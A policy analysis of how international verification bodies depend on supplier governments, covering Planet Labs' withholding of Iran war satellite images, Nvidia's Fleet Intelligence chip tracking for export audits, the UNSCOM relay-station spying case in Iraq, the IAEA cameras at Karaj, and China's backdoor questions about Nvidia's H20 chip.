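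On 4 April Planet gave a different reason, telling customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to voluntarily withhold images of the region. Planet would therefore withhold all such images taken since 9 March until the conflict ended. Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reported for Reuters that the company would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

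Vantor, the American company formerly called Maxar, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. The Pentagon would not comment, so it is unclear whether the request went to every company. But Vantor had already restricted its images under its own policy, which lets it limit who can order new pictures or buy old ones of places where American and allied forces are operating. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reported that other companies had also tightened access, and that not all cited a request from Washington.

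A verification body loses the images whatever the reason for withholding them. In this case, critics doubted that protecting troops was the whole reason. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies told CJR that a two-week delay would have solved the targeting problem, and guessed that the other reason was to avoid embarrassing pictures. Todd Harrison, a former US Air Force officer, took the danger more seriously, telling the BBC that Western commercial images would be enormously valuable to Iran in choosing targets and checking the results.

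### A request instead of an order

Under American law, the government can order the country's satellite imaging companies to withhold images for reasons of national security. Since 1992 every such company has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the licence includes this power, known as shutter control. The order goes to a satellite operator instead of a publisher, so it is hard to challenge on press freedom grounds.

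According to CJR, the government has never formally used this power. In a 2020 revision of the rules, it promised that any restriction would apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". The April restriction covered most of the Middle East and had no fixed end date, so a formal order on the same scale might have been hard to defend. A voluntary request does not have to meet that standard, and a company that agrees to one has no order to appeal.

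Planet also had commercial reasons to agree. Defence and intelligence work was the fastest-growing part of its business and had expanded by more than 50% the year before. Bill Greer, a former Maxar project manager and co-founder of the non-profit satellite venture Common Space, told Murphy in *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure* that when the government is both a company's largest customer and its regulator, "the line between voluntary and involuntary gets very thin". Рудич (2026), in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта*, wrote that some operators get up to 59% of their revenue from American defence and intelligence agencies, but that figure is third-hand, from a New York Times investigation by way of an Israeli television channel.

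A government can also buy up the service. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. The IAEA would have had little chance of outbidding the Pentagon.

Access to donated images is even less secure. In 2025 the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to images that the US government had bought. The IAEA has also relied on donated images, including most of its images of Japan after the 2011 earthquake.

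### When the limits ended

Planet lifted its restriction on images of Iran in early July. Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* reported that the company had released about 250,000 images taken since 9 March. New images were also available, and Al Jazeera's *إثر ضربة أمريكية.. صور أقمار صناعية ترصد أضرارا في مطار إيرانشهر بإيران* used Planet images of an Iranian airport from 8 and 9 July to show damage from an American strike.

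The restrictions on images of the rest of the region have no clear end date. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) announced in its headline that Planet had restored its Middle East images. But LB.ua's *BBC* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the BBC's reporting, said that limits remained on most of the region, including Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza. The BBC's version seems more likely, because later reports still describe restrictions.

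*US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarised a New York Times video from November as saying that the restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where the United States had no official military presence. On 30 November, Euronews reported in *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) that Planet had restricted images of Gaza and southern Lebanon at Washington's request. It is unclear whether these were the limits from April or new ones.

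US government control over commercial satellite imaging may become more formal. The US House intelligence committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the industry. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), the plan's supporters want tighter control over what appears in images sold to customers worldwide.

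### Where else a buyer could go

News organisations that lost access to Planet's images turned to sellers in Europe, South America and Asia. Airbus, in France, charged them a few hundred dollars for a single image. At $300 each, the 1,768 images that the IAEA acquired in 2023 would cost about $530,000, so price alone need not stop the Agency from changing suppliers. Planet's daily coverage of most of the world's land would be harder to replace.

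Free images from Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, filled some of the gap. Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) reported that careful analysis could sometimes get as much information from them as from sharper commercial images. But Christoph Koettl of the New York Times told Murphy that the images were too blurry to make out vehicles.

European satellite images are also subject to government control. Libnanews' *Images satellites* (2026) reported that the EU had confirmed restrictions on its satellite images, and that an investigation had found a 24-hour delay for images of Gaza and the West Bank. A day's delay would rarely matter to nuclear inspectors, but a longer one might.

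Chinese companies had no reason to follow Washington's request, but the United States could still sanction them. On 8 May it sanctioned Chang Guang, which operates China's largest commercial imaging network, and three other entities it accused of supplying images that helped Iran strike American forces, according to Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit*. A verification body that wanted Chinese images for political balance might then have trouble paying for them through Western banks.

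The Washington Post used pictures that Iran had released of damage to American bases. It compared them with older Planet images and with images from Copernicus, and they appeared genuine. In all, the Post counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 US military sites, including ten that it found in older Planet images but not in Iran's pictures. A verification body could do the same with images from an inspected state or its enemies, as long as it had bought good comparison images before the cut-off.

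### What the IAEA could still see

The restrictions came when the IAEA badly needed satellite images, because it had been unable to enter some key Iranian sites since June 2025 or to verify what had happened to about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. On 4 June, while Planet was still withholding images of Iran, AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* cited a diplomatic source who said that, judging from satellite images, the IAEA had seen no activity at key nuclear sites since the war began.

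The Agency therefore still had images of some kind, but AFP did not report who had supplied them or how often they arrived. They might have come from Airbus, from Copernicus, or from Planet under its exception for urgent needs. Vantor restricts only some customers, so it may have kept supplying the Agency. A member state could also have shared its own images. At least some users were getting recent pictures of Iran, since CNN had just used satellite images to count reopened tunnel entrances at Iranian missile bases. This evidence does not show how much the American restrictions reduced the Agency's supply.

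The number of images matters because the Agency was reporting that it had seen nothing. A single picture can show that a lorry came to a tunnel, but only frequent pictures can support the claim that none did. Delays also matter because the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within about a month, and a two-week delay would use up half that time.

### Why counting suppliers misleads

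If a verification body buys images from five companies, its protection against losing supply depends on how many of them would stop supplying images at the same time.

As an illustration, suppose each supplier can photograph a site on one day in three, independently of the others. The chance that none of the five does so on a given day is:

(2/3)⁵ ≈ 13%

Now suppose four of them answer to the same government and withdraw together. The remaining supplier misses two days in three, so 67% of days are uncovered. The table compares other ways of dividing the same five suppliers among governments:

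| Suppliers under each government | Days uncovered in normal times | Days uncovered if the government with the most suppliers withdraws them |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 13% | 20% |
| 2, 2, 1 | 13% | 30% |
| 3, 2 | 13% | 44% |
| 4, 1 | 13% | 67% |
| 5 | 13% | 100% |

In normal times, all five arrangements look equally good. Losing suppliers matters even more when the activity being monitored lasts only a few days. If workers need three days to move containers out of a tunnel, the chance that all five suppliers miss the move is about 0.2%. If only one supplier is left, the chance is about 30%.

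Real suppliers are less independent than this, since clouds can block the view of all the optical satellites at once. It can also be hard to tell which government a company answers to. Lafitte and colleagues credited images to ICEYE of Finland, but CJR lists the company among smaller American providers. Vantor restricted its images, though it says it had not heard from the government. A buyer therefore has to ask who a company's main customers are, as well as where it is registered.

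### A tool for customers becomes a tool for export control

Washington's main aim with AI chips is to keep them out of China. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 to help customers keep track of their GPUs. According to TecnoAndroid (2026), the customer installs a small open-source software agent on each server, which reads data about the GPUs without changing any settings and sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation to confirm that the chips are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. On the older Hopper chips, it only collects data.

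In May 2026 Nvidia promoted its Fleet Intelligence tool as a way to view a worldwide fleet of GPUs, monitor their health and verify their integrity. On 30 November, as Congress prepared to question the company about how its chips had reached China, Nvidia announced that it would also use the tool to combat smuggling. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that Nvidia would require the tool at "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the requirement applies to some of these companies, and the tool will verify which chips they have, and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department.

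Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, but did not say when the new requirement would take effect or how the audits would verify location. The agent runs on a server that the customer controls, so a dishonest customer might be able to give it a false location. Attestation would not catch this, because the signed report does not include the chip's location. Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites in person after delivery, which suggests that it does not rely on the software alone.

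The customer presents the results during an audit, so the government gets less information than it would from a live feed. But the data are on Nvidia's servers, and US authorities may be able to make an American company hand them over. The agent a customer installed to watch for overheating GPUs now also serves another country's export controls.

Customers cannot easily refuse. In November the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American firm with an office in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped get its customers approved.

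### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make such checks a legal duty. It would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. According to Infobae's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, companies could comply through site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, concluded in September that signals would be the cheapest option.

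The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, had opposed the bill in March 2026 as untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. Nvidia did not confirm this.

At the beginning of December 2026 the Act was still a bill. Reuters reported in The Standard that several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip proposals to the annual defence bill, which would improve the proposals' chances of passing. The lawmakers' view of testimony by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could affect whether they did so.

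The Act would only help the government find chips, not switch them off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would make each advanced processor check for a valid licence before operating. If those licences lasted 30 days, for example, whoever issued them could stop every chip within a month by refusing to renew them. That could also prevent a verification body from re-running samples of AI work on its own Nvidia chips.

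### What would keep one government from interfering

Nvidia currently controls the keys, certificates, firmware and reference values used in its attestation, so a verification body that relied on it would have to prevent the US government from using the company to revoke, alter or read the reports.

Revocation is the easiest to deal with, because the verifier decides whether to act on it. The body could keep its own list of rejected chips and treat a revocation by Nvidia only as a warning to investigate. It could also let several countries decide together which chips go on the list. If n countries each have a vote and any k of them can revoke a certificate, then:

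votes a government needs to revoke a certificate = k

votes a government needs to block a revocation = n − k + 1

Suppose the United States, China, one close ally of each, and a neutral country each had one vote. If three votes were needed, neither side could revoke a certificate or block a revocation without the neutral country. But if the United States and its allies held four of the five votes, they could do both, just as they could withdraw four of five satellite suppliers. Voting would also take time, and a thief who had stolen a chip's key could keep forging reports until the countries agreed to revoke its certificate.

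The body could publish a list of the firmware versions it accepts, which would make it harder for Nvidia to give one data centre a special version unnoticed. The list would not help if the government had a hidden function added to the version that everyone used, or if the firmware reported a false hash. To prevent that, someone outside Nvidia would have to review the code and add a second signature to every update, and the chips would have to be designed to reject updates without it. Until then, the body could refuse all updates, but the chips would keep any security flaws that Nvidia had since fixed.

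To keep the reports private, the data centre would have to send them to the verification body instead of to Nvidia. Fleet Intelligence's agent is open source, so programmers could probably adapt it to do this. They could also remove the data on how hard each chip is working, because that data might reveal a laboratory's plans. The inspected state would still want to examine every message before it left the building.

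The body would also need a plan for a sudden cut-off, including spare chips, stored reference values and a way to continue its checks without attestation. When a satellite company stops selling images, its customers know who is responsible, but if thousands of chips in a Chinese data centre failed attestation at once, the cause might be Chinese tampering or an American decision to revoke their certificates. The parties could agree in advance that a mass failure soon after a change by the supplier would not count as evidence against the inspected state until inspectors had visited.

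None of these measures can stop a government from ordering its own company to withdraw support. The supplier state could promise in the agreement not to give such an order, and to disclose any it did give. It could break that promise, but if it did so openly, the other parties would at least know what had happened.

### How much would a company risk for its government?

As with Nvidia, the best reason to expect restraint is that a company caught falsifying reports would lose its foreign customers. Even allied countries would then have a reason to pay for chips of their own. Experts told CJR that Planet's restrictions might similarly send business to suppliers outside the United States. After Ukraine lost access to American images in 2025, companies such as Vantor saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellites.

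Planet withheld images for about three months despite that risk. The risk may have made the company more open, since Planet told its customers about the government's request and later released the Iranian images. But it is impossible to tell how much of this was due to concern for its reputation.

Planet's conduct is also limited evidence about whether a supplier would falsify data. A company can defend withholding images in wartime as a way to save soldiers' lives, but a forged image or a false attestation would be much harder to defend. Critics of Planet and Vantor accused them of withholding images, not of altering them. But customers notice missing images at once, while a false attestation might never be discovered, and fear for its reputation restrains a company only if it thinks it might be caught.

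Nvidia depends less than Planet on selling to the US government, but it needs that government's permission to export its best chips. It also has little left to lose in China, where its data-centre revenue was close to zero by August 2026. Customers elsewhere might leave if Nvidia falsified reports about their own chips, but they would have less reason to do so if the only victim was a Chinese laboratory. The Standard reported that Nvidia had long resisted tighter export controls and only signalled that it was open to them when Congress was about to question its chief executive.

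## Can equipment from one state be kept from spying for it?

Inspectors lose evidence when a satellite company withholds its images. They may also lose evidence they already have if a supplier uses a monitoring device to spy, because the inspected state can then say that the instruments belonged to its enemy. States have made such accusations about UN cameras in Iraq, IAEA cameras in Iran and Nvidia's chips in China. The evidence for the accusation was much stronger in Iraq than in the other two cases.

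### Who designs and pays for the IAEA's equipment

The United States set up the first support programme for IAEA safeguards in 1977. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, member states regarded the Agency as an inspection body, not a research one. The Agency accepted that it needed new equipment and that its members should develop it. There are now 24 programmes, run by 23 states and the European Commission. The list in the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) includes Russia and China but not Iran.

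Agency staff write a proposal for each task and send it to one or more programmes, which can accept or decline. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *U.S. Support Program to IAEA Safeguards* explains that the laboratory manages the American programme under a committee from the Departments of State, Energy and Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A suspicious state could cite the Defense Department's seat as a reason for distrust, though the seat does not show that intelligence services influence the designs.

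In 2022 the programmes had 410 active tasks:

| Programme | Active tasks |
|---|---|
| United States | 105 |
| European Commission | 35 |
| France | 29 |
| United Kingdom | 28 |
| Japan | 26 |
| Germany | 24 |
| Canada | 21 |
| South Korea | 18 |
| Russia | 12 |
| China | 3 |
| Twelve others | 109 |

The United States, its current NATO allies, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the European Commission accounted for 367 of the tasks, or about 90%. Russia and China together had less than 4%. These figures are only a rough guide to influence, since one task may be a training course and another a new camera.

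Some of the tasks concern the devices inspectors rely on most. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, its plan for work that needs outside support, describes a German task to maintain the Agency's main surveillance cameras, including firmware updates. Under other tasks, the United States and the European Commission were developing software to recognise and follow objects in the footage. The Commission's research centre had helped design a laser system that detects movement around stored material, and the Agency was testing it in Belgium and Germany.

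States also lend the Agency staff. According to GAO, their cash contributions paid for 35 "cost-free experts" and 24 junior professional officers in the safeguards department in 2022. Some of them worked on evaluating data. The Agency also asked for a junior officer to help label old surveillance footage to train software. A member state would pay the officer's salary, even though the footage was too confidential to leave headquarters.

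The main argument for this system is that the Agency could not afford to replace it. Its plan for 2022–2023 left €69.1 million of safeguards work without regular funding, compared with €45.7 million in 2018–2019. Covering that from its own budget would have required about €35 million more per year, an increase of nearly a quarter. The Agency would also have had to replace donated research, test sites and expertise, whose value it cannot easily calculate. The United States alone spent $103 million in 2022 on work that supported safeguards indirectly, including research at its national laboratories.

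The IAEA now says it increasingly depends on support from member states. Yet its *Member States Support Programmes* page, which invites more states to join, advertises that donors make no annual commitments.

The unfunded work also includes training, laboratory analysis and computer systems, so the Agency would not need the full amount to become more independent. It could pay for the most sensitive parts itself, such as firmware and devices that sign data, and keep accepting help with the rest.

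### When the designer and the assessor share a government

Under the rule that a different state's programme must assess each new device, a programme can still design one device and assess the next. The UK government's *UK Safeguards Support Programme* treats "instrument development and assessment" as a single area of work. Sandia built the device for copying an operator's data at Springfields and has also published a method for finding weaknesses in safeguards equipment, in *Cybersecurity Assessment Methodology for International Safeguards* by Smartt, Anderson and colleagues.

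An assessor from the same state as the designer could find honest mistakes but would offer little protection against a hidden function, because a government that had ordered one could tell the assessor to ignore it. An assessor from a close ally is better, since at least two governments would have to keep the secret, but an inspected state that distrusts both may see little difference.

A rival of the designer's government would have the strongest motive to find a hidden function in the equipment. However, specialists who examine the equipment also learn how to defeat it. If Russian specialists examined every American camera, Russia could tell a friendly state under inspection about the weaknesses. American specialists who examined a Russian device would pose the same risk.

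States outside both camps could do more of this work. Brazil, South Africa and Switzerland have support programmes, but in 2022 they had only 19 tasks between them, and their laboratories probably have less experience with this kind of equipment. The Agency could start by having one of these states do a second check of any device that transmits data, looking only for functions that are not in the design.

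### The relay stations in Iraq

The best-documented case of spying through an inspection body's equipment comes from Iraq. The UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, in April 1991 to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range of more than 150 km. The IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. UNSCOM also had to make sure that Iraq did not rebuild what was destroyed, so it placed cameras at factories and research centres.

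At first the cameras recorded on tape, and inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations, so inspectors could see distant sites almost immediately. The monitoring system eventually covered more than 300 sites.

The United States supplied the technicians who installed and maintained the relays. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that these technicians were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the stations to intercept Iraqi military communications. The Iraqi army sent these messages between towers in narrow microwave beams, which are hard to pick up from aircraft or satellites. The Americans placed some of the relays near important junctions in the microwave network.

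The messages passed between commanders and infantry and armoured units, and were of little use for finding forbidden weapons. One inspector told Gellman, "We don't have an interest in the troop rotation policy" of an Iraqi corps. An American official said the United States had wanted its own access to Iraqi communications because UNSCOM might not continue to operate as it had. Other officials said they had considered the danger of discrediting international inspections but thought discovery unlikely.

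Gellman's account relies on anonymous officials and on documents describing the operation, and it was published without a photograph of a hidden antenna. Some details support it. UNSCOM's technical staff had noticed short bursts of radio transmission from the ground when American U-2 aircraft flew over, but could not find the source. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also reported encrypted transmissions. Britain intercepted his message and, in May 1997, asked the US National Security Agency for an explanation. These reports suggest that somebody was sending secret data, but not that the data came from the relay stations.

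Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, did not believe the story. He said the stations stood in the open under Iraqi control, and Iraqi technicians often took them apart and would have noticed anything unusual. This is a serious objection, but a relay station needs antennas and radio circuits, so an extra receiver would be easier to hide there than in a device that doesn't need radio.

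### What Washington admitted

The United States was more open about a second operation, which UNSCOM's leaders knew about. Iraqi security units used low-powered radios to direct the hiding of weapons and documents from inspectors, and UNSCOM used commercial scanners to listen to them. The two operations differed in almost every respect that matters to an inspected state:

| | Radio scanners | Video relays |
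|---|---|---|
| Reported target | Security units that hid material from inspectors | Ordinary military communications |
| UNSCOM's knowledge | Its leaders knew and used the results | Its chairmen did not know, though the CIA reportedly told their American deputy |
| US response in 1999 | Confirmed that it had helped, at UNSCOM's request | Neither confirmed nor denied |

After the first press reports in January 1999, officials said the intelligence the United States had received was a by-product of the inspections. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that officials rejected the charge that Washington and UNSCOM had worked together to eavesdrop on Iraqi security units as part of an effort to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The Arms Control Association's *UNSCOM Said to Aid U.S. Spying* summarised reports that the information had nevertheless helped the United States choose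 targets for its air strikes in December 1998.

Participants disagreed about who controlled the scanners. In an article that the Global Policy Forum republished, Ekeus said that UN inspectors had run the operation. Scott Ritter, an American former senior inspector, agreed about the early years but said that the United States took over in April 1998, with the approval of Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler. Ritter said that by July the system was largely automatic and the Americans could listen remotely. The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges* cited a Wall Street Journal report that a device used in 1998 sent its data by satellite to the National Security Agency, which returned only some of it to UNSCOM. Butler denied that UNSCOM had helped anyone spy.

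An inspection body that asks for a device can therefore end up receiving only the data from it that the supplier chooses to share. Iraq had a reasonable complaint about the scanners as well as the relays, though UNSCOM had equally good reason to look for what Iraq was hiding.

Official denials about the relays weakened as more information came out. In January a senior official told reporters that every American on UNSCOM's teams had worked for UNSCOM and had not reported separately. By March, spokesmen for the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA would not repeat a categorical denial. Governments often refuse to discuss intelligence, so this refusal does not prove the story, but together with the officials' detailed accounts it makes the story probable.

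Some of the other accusations have less support. Ritter claimed that a team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 included nine CIA officers who might have organised it, but CBS News noted that he did not prove all his claims.

### What UNMOVIC changed

Iraq shut out UNSCOM after the December 1998 air strikes, and the commission never returned. In March 1999 a UN panel led by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim recommended a stronger monitoring system. The panel also wanted intelligence to go only from governments to the inspectors, except for any discussion needed to understand the intelligence. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, under Resolution 1284. Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, became its chairman.

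The main change was in staffing. Governments had lent UNSCOM many of its experts and kept paying them. UNMOVIC's staff were UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. UNMOVIC paid them from a small share of Iraq's oil revenue, and could use the same money to buy or rent equipment that UNSCOM would have had to borrow. Blix accepted intelligence tips about where to look but offered nothing in exchange.

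UNMOVIC also bought commercial satellite images and set up its own unit to analyse them. It still relied on governments for aerial photography, but in early 2003 it used French aircraft as well as American U-2s. Iraq at first objected to the U-2s but later accepted them.

These changes removed some of the easiest opportunities for spying but could not rule it out, because an employee can secretly work for a government and a bought radio can contain a hidden receiver. UNMOVIC's inspectors were in Iraq for less than four months before the American-led invasion in March 2003, which was too short to test the new rules properly. The IAEA still has regular employees working alongside experts lent by states.

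### The cameras at Karaj

Iran raised a similar suspicion about the IAEA in 2021. That June, an attack that Iran blamed on Israel damaged a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made uranium centrifuge parts. The attack destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there and badly damaged another, and Iran removed all four. When inspectors examined the remains in September, the destroyed camera's storage medium was missing.

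Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs might have used the cameras to prepare the attack, and refused to let the Agency install new ones while they investigated. The Agency could no longer tell how many centrifuge parts Iran was making.

On 15 December the two sides agreed to replace the cameras. The Agency would first give Iranian security and judicial officials a sample camera and technical information, and the officials would examine the camera with inspectors present. Two days later Rafael Grossi, the Agency's Director General, showed the same type of camera to journalists and called the sabotage theory absurd. The cameras at Karaj stored their recordings in a sealed housing and had no connection that would let anyone outside watch or retrieve them.

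Iran also held the recordings. In February 2021 it had stopped the extra monitoring it had accepted under its 2015 nuclear agreement. It let the cameras keep running but kept what they recorded. A saboteur who wanted the footage would have had to get it from inside Iran.

The sample showed what a normal camera of that type could do, but not whether someone had altered the four cameras at Karaj. The missing storage medium made this harder to check. However, Iran had held the cameras since the attack and published no evidence of a transmitter or any other alteration. The attackers could also have learned about the workshop in other ways, such as from an employee or satellite images.

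Iran accepted new cameras that month, but moved the work to Isfahan in January 2022. In June, Iran removed 27 cameras around the country after the Agency's Board criticised it for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. This time a diplomatic dispute prompted the removal, not a discovery about the equipment.

### A complaint or a pretext?

A state can have both a real complaint and something to hide. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years while accusing them of spying, and Gellman concluded that his findings supported both sides' accounts. An accuser's bad record is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the accusation. A lack of proof does not show that the accusation is false either, because Iraq made the charge long before anyone published details of the relay stations.

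A state's complaint about spying is stronger if the device could have done what the state describes. The relay stations could receive and send radio signals, and the people who maintained them came from a government that wanted to eavesdrop on the Iraqi army. The cameras at Karaj had no radio link, so Iran's theory required an unknown alteration as well as a motive.

If the state believes that a camera contains a transmitter, it can leave the seals in place and ask for a joint examination by specialists whom neither side controls. They could X-ray the camera, compare its parts and software with those of a sealed reference copy, and run it in a shielded room while recording its radio signals. If the state removes parts, refuses outside examination or loses the camera's memory, its claim becomes harder to confirm.

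The remedy a state asks for is another clue to its motives. A state worried about a radio link may demand a camera without one, or ask that its own staff carry the data. If it rejects every replacement and demands an end to inspections, espionage is probably not its only concern. By this standard, Iran's demand for a sample camera was reasonable, but its long exclusion of the Agency from Karaj was harder to justify.

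The verification body needs to record who designed, repaired and carried each device, and keep a reference copy that the supplier cannot reach, so that it is able to admit a fault. UNSCOM had little control over the American engineer who designed the relays. He told it so little about his repeated maintenance visits that its director of operations, himself a US Air Force colonel, clashed with him, and Washington eventually recalled the colonel. A rule requiring a second technician from another country on every visit would have made secret changes harder.

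### The right to examine an inspector's equipment

Some treaties let the inspected state check equipment before inspectors use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this in Part II of its Verification Annex. Under paragraph 27, the member states together approve a list of equipment, and an inspected state may not stop inspectors from bringing approved items they need. Paragraph 29 gives the state the right to examine those items at the point of entry, with inspectors present. The state can exclude any item that does not match its approved description or lacks the documents and markings that identify it.

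The 1996 test-ban treaty has a similar procedure for on-site inspections in Part II of its Protocol. Paragraph 38 requires the treaty organisation to certify that equipment is properly calibrated and protected, and to attach seals so that the inspected state can check this when the equipment arrives. The state may exclude equipment that lacks certification or does not fit the inspection's mandate. Paragraph 40 lets the organisation borrow equipment from member states. The treaty is not in force, so no state has used these rights in a real inspection.

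Both treaties try to prevent a state from using its concern about spying to block an inspection. Members argue over a device's permitted functions beforehand, when they approve the list. At the airport, the state can dispute only whether the item is the one they approved.

This protects a state against an unapproved device or a last-minute swap, but does little against a hidden function in the approved design, which every item on the list would share. The state also has little time to check the equipment and no right to take it apart. Simmons's hidden channel would pass the check too, because messages inside valid signatures leave no trace on the device.

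The IAEA's model safeguards agreement gives the host no equally explicit right to examine equipment, so Iran and the Agency had to negotiate one at Karaj during a crisis. A standing procedure would have been useful, but it would also need to cover equipment that stays in place for years. A check on arrival in Iraq would have missed any antenna that technicians added later, so the host would need to examine a device again after each repair.

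Besides inspecting the hardware, the host can record every message and compare the amount of data with what the parties agreed, provided the device has no radio and sends its readings only through a cable the host controls. The inspectors' signature prevents the host from changing the readings undetected. Delaying transmission also helps, because week-old pictures are less useful for planning an attack, but inspectors would then learn of a violation a week late.

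### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers to comply with American export limits. The United States had blocked its sale in April but indicated about two weeks before the summons that it would allow sales again.

The regulator asked Nvidia to explain "backdoor" security risks and provide supporting documents. It gave two reasons. American politicians wanted advanced chips to have tracking functions, and unnamed American AI experts had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The first was true, as the Chip Security Act had been before Congress since May. But that bill would require location checks, which suggests that its supporters did not think existing chips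 provided them. The regulator did not identify a circuit, a piece of firmware or an intercepted signal.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors through which anyone could gain remote access or control. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial, titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that criminals and hostile governments could also exploit a secret way to disable a chip. This is a good reason for Nvidia not to build one, but it does not show that the H20 lacks one. Customers cannot check the denial themselves because much of the relevant firmware is closed.

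The suspicion had commercial effects even though no finding was made public. An account linked to China's state broadcaster said the H20 was unsafe, and in August the press reported that officials had urged Chinese companies to avoid it, especially for government work. Nvidia asked some suppliers to pause production. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

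The later collapse of Nvidia's data-centre sales in China is weak evidence about whether the accusation was true, because American export controls had also reduced sales and China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. No Chinese agency is known to have published technical proof of a hidden function by late 2026.

China had many H20s and laboratories capable of studying them, so the lack of published proof counts slightly in Nvidia's favour. It would count for more if China had said which tests it ran. A government that found a hidden weakness might also keep it secret and use it against the same chips elsewhere.

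Nvidia's later plan to use Fleet Intelligence in American export audits makes the worry about tracking more reasonable than it seemed in 2025, but it does not show that the H20 contained a hidden tracker.

The two allegations also differ in how easily China could test them. A chip that reports its location has to transmit data, so engineers could run it in a shielded room with a single network cable and record everything it sends. The test would have to run for a long time and under many conditions, since a tracker might report only rarely or hide its message in ordinary traffic. A data centre that blocks all unapproved connections would stop most such reports even if nobody found the tracker.

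A remote shutdown function could remain inactive for years while the chip worked normally. A particular pattern in a firmware update or in the data the chip processes might then trigger it. Cutting the network connection would block a direct command, but not one that the operator unknowingly loaded with new software. To rule that out, China would have to examine the circuits and firmware in detail. Failing that, it could limit the damage by keeping enough chips from other makers to continue its most important work.
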